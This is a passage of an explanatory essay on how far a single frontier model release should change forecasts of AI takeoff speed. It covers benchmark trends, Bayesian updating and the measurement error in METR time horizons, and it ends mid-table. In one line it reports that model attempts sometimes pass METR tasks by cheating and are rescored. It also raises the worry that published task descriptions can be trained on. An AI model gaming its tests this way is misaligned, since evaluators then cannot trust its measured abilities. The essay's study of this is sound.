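# How much a single frontier model release should shift beliefs about AI takeoff speed

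## Takeoff speed and what a model release can show about it

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence goes from one stated level of ability to a much higher one, such as from AI that can do all the programming at an AI company to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Governments and companies would have time to see what the new systems do and respond if this took ten years, but mostly would not if it took six months. Nobody has watched a takeoff happen, so every estimate relies on a theory of how AI research works and on evidence from today's systems. Much of that evidence comes when a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google releases a frontier model, which is a model at or near the highest general ability available at the time. Benchmark scores appear within days, and people revise their expectations based on them. How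 much they should revise depends first on which expectation they are revising.

A timeline is a forecast of the date at which AI reaches a stated level, and it can change a lot while the expected takeoff speed stays the same. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, shows this. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his median date for the automation of coding (the date he thinks is as likely to be too late as too early) from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Results from three newly evaluated models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were among their reasons. But their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the forecast time between the two milestones did not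 get much shorter. Kokotajlo made only minor changes to the settings that govern takeoff.

### Measuring a takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the best-known economic measure of takeoff speed in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it about every 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than any past growth in world output. The measure is practical because statisticians already track output, but it lags because AI affects output only after firms have put it to work.

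Tom Davidson, who built one of the first detailed models of takeoff, measures the time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do 100% of them, weighting the tasks by their economic value. His measure depends on what AI is able to do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. It is hard to say when AI crossed the 20% line because there is no agreed list of the tasks.

The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from a later milestone, the automated coder, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which makes the company's human researchers dispensable as well. Then comes top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and finally superintelligence. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a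 podcast interview, Lifland roughly defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median human.

These measures can give different takeoff speeds for the same history. AI might pass Davidson's 20% threshold years before it can replace a programming staff, so a takeoff that lasts one year on the AI Futures Project's measure could last four or five on his. Christiano's measure can differ from both, because an economy has to build things. In *AI 2027*, the "intelligence explosion", in which AI research done by AI feeds on itself, takes up 2027, and an "industrial explosion" of robots building more robots follows in 2028. Someone less sure of the second step can expect a much longer interval. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion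 produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, yet his median for full automation is 2040. Model scores are evidence about how fast AI capabilities are advancing, but they are much weaker evidence about how long factories, power plants and regulators will take.

### What forecasters currently expect

Lifland is one of the few people who give explicit estimates of takeoff length. In the AXRP interview, he gives a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence and an 80th percentile of ten years or a bit more. The interview came out in August 2026, but its figures appear to predate the April update. At the end of 2025, he put a 30% probability on takeoff taking less than one year and 60% on it taking less than three.

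In *AI 2027*, the same transition takes about a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. At that pace, the takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029, before any adjustment for slower growth in computing power and staff. A later note on the same page raises the pace to about 75%, which would shorten the takeoff to 16 months.

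Most other recent forecasts give dates, from which the reader has to infer takeoff speed. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress, and several forecasters changed their views sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all now think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028. They therefore see a large chance that the second milestone follows the first within months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, whose 2018 essay argued for a slow takeoff, now sees a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government arrives within a year, again if nobody deliberately slows down. If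 no company has yet automated all its coding, this implies at least a one in three chance of a takeoff shorter than a year. Patel has also changed his own forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI that equals the best human experts in every field by 2030 and plausibly in 2027, soon after the automation of AI research. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away.

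Not everyone has gone as far. Erdil gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he expects full superintelligence to follow quickly once one exists. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thinks many of the same people should have made much of this revision months earlier. Both criticisms could be fair, since a person can revise too late and then revise too far.

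Subtracting one median arrival date from another does not reliably give the median length of takeoff. In the AXRP interview, Lifland's medians for the automated coder and for top-expert-dominating AI were three years apart, but his median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years. For example, suppose automated coding is equally likely to take 2, 4 or 7 years, and the takeoff after it is equally likely, and independently, to take 1, 2 or 8. The median times are 4 years for automated coding and 2 years for takeoff, but the median of the nine possible totals is 8 years. Subtracting 4 from 8 suggests a four-year takeoff, twice the actual median. The discrepancy comes from the long tails of the distributions, and AI forecasts have very long tails.

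### What testers measure at a release

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or faults to repair in real software, with a way of marking the answers. The score is usually the share of tasks that the model gets right. Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to compare, but once the best models score close to 100%, they can't show much further improvement. Percentage scores also make it hard to measure how much a model has improved, since going from 50% to 60% may take much less new ability than going from 89% to 99%.

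METR's time horizon measures a model's ability as a length of time instead of a percentage. METR records how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives a model the same tasks. Models tend to succeed at the short ones and fail at the long ones. METR fits a curve to the success rate against task length, and the horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, however long the model runs. In the April 2026 update, Kokotajlo put the current doubling time of the horizon at 4 months and Lifland put it at 4.5, where both had earlier said 5.5. A 4-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by eight in a year, while a 5.5-month doubling time multiplies it by about four and a half. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often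 do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is around 20 times longer than on METR's suite, where the author had expected it to be about four times longer.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, puts many benchmarks on one scale. Roughly, the method gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Two models with no useful benchmark in common can be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. Lifland likes the index because it draws on so much data. Its points have no natural unit, and only differences between models are meaningful. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project set the current ECI level in its forecasting model to 161 and the rate of increase to 15 points a year.

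### Level, slope and acceleration

All of these instruments measure a model's current level of capability, with some error. The slope is the rate at which that level rises, and estimating it takes at least two models. Acceleration is a lasting increase in the slope, so detecting it takes even more models.

Suppose the best model in January scores 150 on an index that has been rising by 15 points a year. The trend predicts 157.5 for July. A new model released in July scores 161.5, which leaves a residual (measured score minus predicted score) of 4 points. At least three explanations fit. The July test may have overstated the model's ability. The company may have found a one-off improvement, with progress then continuing at the old rate from a higher base. Or the slope may have risen in January from 15 points a year to 23.

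| | January | July | Next January | Next July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky measurement | 150 | 161.5 | 165 | 172.5 |
| One-off jump | 150 | 161.5 | 169 | 176.5 |
| Acceleration | 150 | 161.5 | 173 | 184.5 |

The three rows are identical in July. A jump and an acceleration differ by 4 points six months later and by 8 points after a year, so distinguishing them requires later models.

Small differences in the assumed curvature of the time-horizon trend can greatly change long-range forecasts. The AI Futures Project's model has a setting for whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that one setting could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

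### From a score to a belief about takeoff

Confirming that progress has accelerated doesn't explain why. At the end of 2025 Kokotajlo considered two explanations for the faster progress since 2024. One was that companies had begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Under this explanation, progress would slow again because companies couldn't keep increasing reinforcement learning so quickly once it took up most of their computing power. The other was that the time horizon had begun the upward bend that some theories predict a year or two before it goes off the chart. He leaned towards the first. By the following April, newly evaluated models had stayed on the fast trend and he shortened his estimate of the doubling time, but these results didn't establish which explanation was right.

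Takeoff speed also depends heavily on whether, once AI does all the research, each doubling of research uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up research) takes less time than the one before. No current score measures this directly, so two people can agree on every benchmark result to date and still disagree about it. More capable AI shortens the next doubling by choosing better experiments, but ideas also get harder to find, which lengthens it. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, ten doublings then take about 19 months. The group's replacement model, from the end of 2025, has a median ratio of 1.2 when better research judgement is the only thing improving, and at that ratio the same ten doublings take 13 years. More computing power would shorten this, and in 38% of the simulations the doublings still got faster.

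Odds can show how much a result at the end of such a chain should shift a belief. A 25% chance of a fast takeoff is odds of 1 to 3 in favor. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under the other, and it multiplies the odds. If a result is twice as probable in worlds headed for a fast takeoff as in other worlds, the odds become 2 to 3, or 40%. If it is equally probable in both, the ratio is 1 and the odds should not change, however impressive the result. In 2026, a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether OpenAI's Astra model had influenced its forecast. The reply was no, because the forecast already assumed a series of ever more powerful models every few months.

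In this example, which uses invented numbers, a score bears on takeoff speed only through whether progress has accelerated. An above-trend score has a 60% chance of appearing if progress has accelerated and a 30% chance if it hasn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2 for acceleration. Acceleration by this date has a 70% chance in worlds headed for a fast takeoff and a 40% chance in the rest. The chance of seeing the score is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51 in the fast worlds and 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42 in the others. The likelihood ratio for a fast takeoff is therefore only about 1.2, which raises its probability from 25% to 29%. A forecaster who applied the ratio of 2 directly to takeoff would have raised it to 40%.

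Evidence that enters later in the chain of inference from a model release to takeoff speed is weakened less, because fewer uncertain steps remain. For example, the largest single influence on the November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues was METR's estimate of how much AI already speeds up Anthropic's progress. That estimate concerns the cause of an acceleration as well as its size.

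## How far one new result should move a trend and a belief

A new score can change both the estimated slope of a trend and the probability that the slope has risen. How much each should change depends on the new score's distance from the earlier trend (the residual), how noisy the scores are, and how likely the forecaster thought a change in slope was before the release.

### Refitting the trend line

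The usual way to estimate a slope is least squares, which picks the straight line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the data. Suppose a line already runs through n scores and one more arrives with residual r. Let d be the time from the average of the old release dates to the new date, and let S be the sum of the squared distances of the old dates from their average. Refitting the line changes its slope by

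r × (d/S) / (1 + 1/n + d²/S)

Least squares finds the slope by multiplying each date's distance from the average date by the matching score's distance from the average score, adding up the products and dividing by S. A new score exactly on the old line would increase the sum of products and S in the same proportion, leaving the slope unchanged, so only the residual changes it. A late release has a larger d than one near the middle of the record, so it tilts the line more. A longer record has a larger S, so a new score tilts the line less. The bracket at the end measures how uncertain the old line's prediction was, as a multiple of the variance of the ordinary scatter. The 1 is for scatter in the new score, 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height and d²/S for uncertainty about its slope.

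Epoch AI publishes a table of the models that set a record on its capabilities index when they came out. Thirteen of those released up to September 2026 were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first twelve run from OpenAI's o1-mini (September 2024, 136.6 points) to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026, 161.7 points). A least-squares line through them rises by 14.0 points a year and predicts 161.8 for the thirteenth, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That model came out on June 9, 2026 and scored 162.5, which is 0.7 points above the prediction.

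Here n is 12, d is 0.82 years and S is 2.77, so a residual of one point moves the slope by 0.22 points a year. Fable 5 therefore raised the slope from 14.0 to 14.2 points a year. It also raised the line's forecast for June 2027 by 0.3 points, or about eight days of progress at that rate.

A six-point surprise would have been large, since five points on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. Yet it would have raised the slope by only about 10%, to 15.4 points a year, and the forecast for June 2027 by 2.8 points, or about ten weeks of progress.

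A surprise of this size came five months later. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, had scored 174. The September trend line gives 167.9 for that date, so the residual is 6.1. With Fable 5.2 as the next record after Fable 5, the formula raises the slope from 14.2 to 15.6. This figure is rough because it leaves out the records that other models set in the autumn, and because Epoch had just changed its scoring method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. Bogaart and colleagues called the score "just one data point", and a forecaster who trusts a constant slope should agree.

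Such a high score gives reason to doubt that the slope is constant. The twelve earlier records scatter around their trend line with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The prediction for Fable 5.2 has a standard error of about 1.4 points once uncertainty in the line is included, and the model beat that prediction by more than four standard errors. A gap that large would almost never occur with a constant slope and noise of that size. Either the scores are noisier than the earlier scatter suggests, or the best models have stopped following the line.

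### When the slope itself can change

Least squares fits a single slope to the whole record, so each new release moves the slope less as the record grows. With releases every two months, a one-point residual moves the slope by about 0.20 points a year at the thirteenth release and by 0.055 at the twenty-fifth. After four years of data, progress could speed up sharply and the fitted slope would barely change for several releases. This is the main objection to using the formula as a rule for revising beliefs.

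The slope has changed before. Epoch AI estimates that its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The change began to show in the scores of the first reasoning models. When o1-mini came out, it scored 4 points above Epoch's trend line for models without reasoning, which was then at 132.6. Three months later, o1 scored more than 8 points above the same line. A forecaster who kept to the old slope of about 6 points a year would have had to explain away a growing gap.

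A Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track moving objects from noisy readings, lets the slope drift by a random amount between releases. At each release, it predicts the score, compares the prediction with the measurement, and moves its estimates of both the level and the slope by a share of the difference. It gives the same slope as least squares if there is no drift, but with some drift, older scores gradually count for less in estimating the current slope and the newest counts for more.

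The table assumes a release every two months, scatter of 1.2 points, and enough releases for the filter to settle. Drift is the standard deviation of the change in slope over one year.

| Drift in the slope over a year | Change in slope per point of residual | Slope after a six-point surprise |
|---|---|---|
| None (least squares, twelve earlier records) | 0.22 | 15.4 |
| 1 point a year | 0.29 | 15.8 |
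| 2 points a year | 0.54 | 17.2 |
| 3 points a year | 0.76 | 18.6 |
| 5 points a year | 1.16 | 21.0 |

More drift raises the weight on the newest result, because the old slope is a poorer guide. More scatter lowers it. At a drift of 3, for example, doubling the scatter to 2.4 points cuts the weight from 0.76 to 0.42. Longer gaps between releases raise the weight, since the slope has had more time to change, and any change has had more time to affect the level.

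It is hard to say which row is right. A drift of 3 would make a change like the one in 2024 fairly ordinary over five years, but a single change is weak evidence for any particular drift. The twelve reasoning records stayed close to one straight line for nineteen months, which is evidence against a large drift. Much of the disagreement over whether people overreact to releases comes from different assumptions about the drift. Two people can apply the same rule correctly, yet the one who thinks the slope hardly ever changes will find a jump from 14 to 18.6 an absurd response to one model, while the one who thinks it changes every year will find it stubborn to move only to 15.4.

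Whichever row a forecaster picks, a filter that makes a large upward revision after one high score will also make a large downward revision if the next model falls back to the old trend. The drift of 3 also makes the current slope much less certain, with a standard error of about 2.3 points a year, compared with 0.7 for the constant-slope fit through twelve records.

### Weighing acceleration against a steady trend

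This form of the Kalman filter is designed for many small changes in slope and adjusts its estimates in proportion to each residual. If the slope stays constant for years and then changes abruptly, comparing two hypotheses directly makes more sense. Suppose that progress either continues at 14 points a year or rose to 21 just after the last release. That 1.5-fold increase is within the range of current estimates. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's scores rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and scores across all developers rising at 1.4 times their earlier rate.

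Two months after the change, the faster trend is only 1.17 points above the steady one. Call this gap g and the standard deviation of the scatter s. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the likelihood ratio for acceleration is

exp[(g × r − g²/2) / s²]

where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. If the new model scores exactly what acceleration predicts, so that r equals g, the ratio is 1.6. A forecaster who gave acceleration a 30% chance should now give it 41%. A score exactly on the old trend gives a ratio of 0.62, which lowers 30% to 21%. Smaller accelerations are much harder to see. If the slope had risen to 17.5 instead of 21, the typical ratio after one release would be only 1.13.

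Evidence then builds quickly, because the gap between the two trends widens with every release and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows with the square of the gap. The combined ratio is typically 11 by the second release and 750 by the third. These figures falsely assume that the forecaster knows the old trend exactly and that errors in different scores are independent.

The old trend is uncertain, so a run of high scores might mean that its slope was 15 all along. The new scores can also share errors, because a measurement fault can raise a whole group of new models together, which looks like progress. The next table shows the combined likelihood ratio when every score lands where acceleration predicts. The middle column uses an old trend estimated from Epoch's first twelve reasoning records. The last column also allows for an error common to all the new scores, with an invented but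 plausible standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Releases since the change | Old trend known exactly | Old trend estimated | Old trend estimated, plus shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 11 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 750 | 21 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 1.4 million | 190 | 25 |

The allowance for shared error is not excessive. Epoch fits all the scores jointly, so one model's score can shift when results for others come in. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives them 169 and 166. The gap between the models differs by one point across the two sources, but each model's score differs by two or three, which is more than the whole effect of acceleration at the first release. A forecaster should therefore take the new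 score and the old trend from the same version of the index. Even then, some choices affect the strongest models most, including how the index handles a model that gets every question on a benchmark right (Tim H, 2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*). The record list also counts o3 and o3-pro separately, as it does GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, although each pair consists of two versions of one system.

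The actual likelihood ratio for Fable 5 was about 1.1. The model came out 47 days after the previous record and beat the old trend by 0.7 points. A slope of 21 would have added only 0.9 points in that time. Such a result is only slightly more likely if progress had accelerated in April than if nothing had changed.

The strength of the evidence from Fable 5.2 depends heavily on the noise estimate. Suppose that the acceleration, if it happened, began when Fable 5 came out in June. With the standard error of 1.4 points from the simple line fit, the ratio for acceleration is over 900. But Epoch's own 90% prediction interval for the score on the release date is wider, from 164.4 to 173.9, because it also includes errors in the scores themselves. With a bell curve of that width, the ratio falls to about 5, so the same score goes from near-proof of acceleration to moderately strong evidence.

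A very large residual can also produce a huge likelihood ratio between two hypotheses that both explain it badly. Such a ratio is little help in identifying the true hypothesis, which may be missing from the comparison. In the two-hypothesis comparison with scatter of 1.2 points, a residual of 6 points at the first release gives a ratio of about 80 in favor of acceleration over the steady trend, even though acceleration predicts a residual of only 1.17. Suppose instead that the company may have made a one-off change that could raise or lower the score, with a standard deviation of 3 points. That hypothesis makes the score more than 200 times as probable as acceleration does.

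This is why very large surprises can be less informative about the slope than a run of modest ones. Three releases in a row that are 1.2, 2.3 and 3.5 points above the old trend fit acceleration well and a one-off jump poorly. Someone who dismisses each release as one data point and forgets it will miss an acceleration. The right response to the first row of the table is a small revision that carries over to the second and third releases.

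### From acceleration to takeoff

Suppose for illustration that acceleration would have a 60% chance of being under way by now if the world is headed for a fast takeoff, and a 30% chance if it is headed for a slow one. Even proof of acceleration would then favor a fast takeoff by a likelihood ratio of only 2 to 1. That would raise a forecaster's probability of a fast takeoff from 50% to 67%.

A score that falls short of proof has to give less. Write a for the probability of acceleration under a fast takeoff, b for the probability under a slow one, and L for the likelihood ratio that the scores give for acceleration. If the scores bear on takeoff only through acceleration, the ratio for a fast takeoff is

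(a × L + 1 − a) / (b × L + 1 − b)

As L grows without limit, this ratio approaches its upper bound, a/b. For the typical first release, where L is 1.6, the ratio is 1.36/1.18, or about 1.15 to 1, which moves a 50% belief to 53.5%. Fable 5's actual score moves it to about 51%.

The bound also makes some of the earlier disagreement about noise less important. With the same inputs, a ratio of 5 for acceleration moves the probability of a fast takeoff from 50% to 61%, and a ratio of 900 moves it to just under 67%. Two people whose ratios for Fable 5.2 differ by a factor of 180 should therefore differ by only six percentage points about takeoff, if they agree on everything else.

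They may well disagree about other things. Nobody has measured a or b, and the answer is sensitive to both. Each forecaster in the table starts at 50%.

| Acceleration by now if takeoff is fast / slow | After one typical release | If acceleration is certain | If acceleration is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 30% | 53.5% | 66.7% | 36.4% |
| 60% / 50% | 51.1% | 54.5% | 44.4% |
| 90% / 30% | 56.6% | 75.0% | 12.5% |
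| 80% / 10% | 58.3% | 88.9% | 18.2% |

The second row suits someone who thinks companies could speed up progress for a while just by spending more, whatever happens later. The last row suits someone who thinks progress speeds up only when AI has begun to speed up AI research. That person can reasonably make a large revision once acceleration is established, but the first release raises a 50% belief only to 58%.

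If acceleration is real, it will soon show in the scores, and small revisions will add up. With the 60% and 30% inputs and the most cautious column of likelihood ratios for acceleration, which allows for shared error, four releases that all land where acceleration predicts raise the probability of a fast takeoff from 50% to 51%, then 55%, 61% and 65%. No step is larger than six points. By the fourth release, the probability has risen nearly as far as evidence of acceleration can move it, so a fifth on the same path would add almost nothing.

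By late 2026 this may already have happened for many people. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) drew on extensive access to the company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Someone persuaded by this assessment might put the probability of current acceleration at 95% if takeoff will be fast and 85% if it will be slow. Proof of acceleration would then raise their probability of fast takeoff only from 50% to 53%, because they would now expect acceleration in either case.

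The bound of a/b applies only to the fact that progress has sped up. The size and cause of the acceleration can have their own likelihood ratios. A fivefold increase in the slope might be much stronger evidence for a fast takeoff than a 1.5-fold increase, and the 60% and 30% inputs would not apply to it. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. An acceleration driven by AI bears more on takeoff than one driven by spending, because the improved models can speed up the next round of research.

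Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, makes the case for a large revision in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The argument depends mostly on that condition. A doubled slope that stays doubled reaches any given level in half the time, but a slope that keeps doubling gets there much sooner. One more score on the index cannot distinguish between the two, because it is even weaker evidence about a change in the acceleration than about the acceleration itself.

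### Why expected revisions average to zero

A forecaster can check a planned revision before the result is known, because the possible revised probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, should average to the current one. Under the 60% and 30% inputs, with fast and slow takeoff equally likely, the overall probability of acceleration is 45%. Learning that it is happening would raise the probability of a fast takeoff to 66.7%, and learning that it isn't would lower it to 36.4%. The weighted average is 0.45 × 66.7% + 0.55 × 36.4%, or 50%, the same as the starting probability.

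For someone who revises by the rules of probability, the probability they expect to hold after a release, on average, must equal the one they hold now. This is often called conservation of expected evidence. If you expected the next release to raise your probability from 50% to 55% on average, you would already have grounds to believe 55%. Anyone who plans to become more confident in a fast takeoff after a high score must therefore plan to become less confident after a low or middling one. With the trend estimated from twelve records, a first release exactly on the old trend should lower a probability of 50% to about 47%.

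In the summer of 2026, new releases scored below trend. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6, while Epoch AI's trend line stood above 163. By September 1 the line had reached 165.2, and the record was still Fable 5's 162.5. A trend fitted only to record-setting models excludes results like these, and people tend not to report the lack of a new record. But a forecaster who revised sharply upward for Fable 5.2 in November should have revised somewhat downward in August.

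The possible revisions, weighted by their probabilities, must average zero, but they need not be equal in size. Suppose another record within six months has a 95% chance if takeoff will be fast and an 85% chance if it will be slow. A forecaster who gives fast takeoff a 50% chance then expects the record with 90% probability, and moves to 52.8% if it comes and to 25% if it doesn't. A well-calibrated forecaster can therefore make many small upward revisions in a row, each correct, and then one large downward revision when an expected model fails to appear. For the same reason, the AI Futures Project's decision to leave its forecast alone after Astra makes sense.

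How surprising a result is therefore depends on what the forecaster expected, which can differ from the trend line. Before Fable 5.2 came out, traders in the play-money Manifold market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* put the chance of a score above 170 by the end of the year at 73%. The trend line would only just have reached 170 by then. The market's median was around 174, so Fable 5.2 reached the expected year-end record about seven weeks early. Someone who shared the market's forecast had already made most of the revision that someone relying on the trend line had to make in November.

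The same rules limit how much total revising a forecaster should expect to do. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of yes, so it is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. On average, the square of each revision equals the uncertainty that the news removes. In the example with the 60% and 30% inputs, learning for certain whether progress has accelerated lowers the expected uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.227, a reduction of only about 9%.

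Over a series of releases, the expected sum of the squared revisions to a belief can't exceed the initial uncertainty, measured as variance. Suppose a leading model comes out every two months for five years, and together these thirty releases settle whether takeoff will be fast. Starting from 50%, the typical revision per release (the square root of the average square) would be about nine percentage points. It would be smaller if other news helped settle the question or if the question were still open at the end.

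A forecaster can sometimes revise by much more than nine points, but not at every release. Someone who swings by 20 points at each of the thirty releases has squared revisions that total 1.2, almost five times the expected maximum, and is very probably responding to noise. Someone who moves by one point each time has a total of only 0.003. If the releases do settle the question, that person will have updated far too slowly, or will have to make almost the whole revision at once when the answer becomes obvious.

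## How precisely a single model can be measured

A surprising score justifies a large revision only to the extent that it is accurate. Testers publish error estimates, and METR documents its estimates unusually well, but its intervals are very wide. Its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, covers more than a year of progress.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

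Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to describe a model's ability in human terms. To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to finish each task as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took while checking the task. The suite METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks.

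METR then runs the model on each task, usually six to eight times. Software around the model gives it tools and lets it work through many steps. Each attempt either passes or fails, and reviewers look for attempts that passed by cheating and rescore them.

The next step turns the passes and failures into a horizon. In the model that METR uses, the chance of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

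where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. A program finds the h and β that make the model's actual results most probable. A task in a family of n tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts four times as much as a single task instead of 16 times as much.

METR calculates the interval with a bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the existing data. It draws task families at random, with some repeated and others left out. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval. Its width shows how much the estimated horizon could have changed if METR had written different tasks of the same kind.

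More attempts at the same tasks wouldn't narrow the interval much. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it a hundred times would measure its success rate on those tasks precisely, but a different set might contain more tasks that it always fails.

The curve is also shallow, which makes it hard to locate the point where it crosses 50%. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%, imply a β of about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task lowers the chance of success only from 50% to 40%. If a lucky choice of tasks raises a model's success rate near its horizon by ten percentage points, the estimated horizon therefore roughly doubles. Luck of that size is ordinary, since the standard error of the success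 rate is ten points with 25 tasks that the model either always passes or always fails.

### An interval of fourteen months

METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of the interval is 11 times the bottom, a difference of 3.5 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the interval spans 14 months of progress, from about five and a half months behind the central estimate to about eight months ahead of it. At the seven-month doubling time that METR first estimated, it spans two years.

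In a clarification for METR, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors said they had no idea whether the true time horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. That gap is equivalent to nearly four months of progress.

The interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. Suppose the horizon had been doubling every four months, and progress became 1.5 times as fast at the last release, two months ago. The faster trend is now a quarter of a doubling ahead of the old one. If a new model falls exactly on the faster trend, the likelihood ratio for acceleration is 1.04, which raises a 30% belief in acceleration to 31%. A single time horizon is therefore almost useless for detecting a recent change in slope, although it can easily show that a model is far better than one from two years earlier.

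Even this interval accounts only for how the result might vary across other tasks of the same kind. When METR applied the method to other kinds of work, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, a gap of five to seven doublings.

### Too few long tasks

In 2025 the horizons of the best models rose from about one hour to about four, and only 14 tasks in the original suite took people that long. Critics objected that one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, succeeded at about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours, yet METR put its horizon at 59 minutes because it failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which the critics believed held only six. They also pointed out that METR had published descriptions of the tasks, so a company could train for them, even by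 accident.

In the clarification, a METR employee agreed in part, saying that the number of tasks had been adequate at first but was becoming a problem because the suite lacked tasks longer than two hours. The employee still defended the trend, arguing that the tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, so an error in one model's horizon barely changes the long-run doubling time. Another employee, speaking personally, responded to the suspicion that the choice of curve had produced the exponential trend by saying that many other curves give the same result. These are good defenses of a trend over six years, but people reacting to a release are usually reacting to a single data point.

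*METR Time Horizons* reports that METR revised the suite in January 2026, adding longer tasks and removing some flawed ones, which raised the total from about 170 to 228. It puts recent growth in the horizon at about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months, and treats METR's higher estimate of the rate of progress as the main news in the revision.

In March METR found that its fitting program had mistakenly penalized large values of β, which made every curve a little too flat. A flatter curve raises the estimated horizon of a strong model and lowers that of a weak one. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about 1.3 months of progress at the four-month doubling time. That is small compared with the interval for Opus 4.5, but the mistake had made the whole trend too steep because it affected strong and weak models differently.

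METR then redid the calculation in other reasonable ways. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 changed the most, because it was closest to the upper limit of what the task suite can measure. The last column of the table assumes a four-month doubling time.

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Progress lost |
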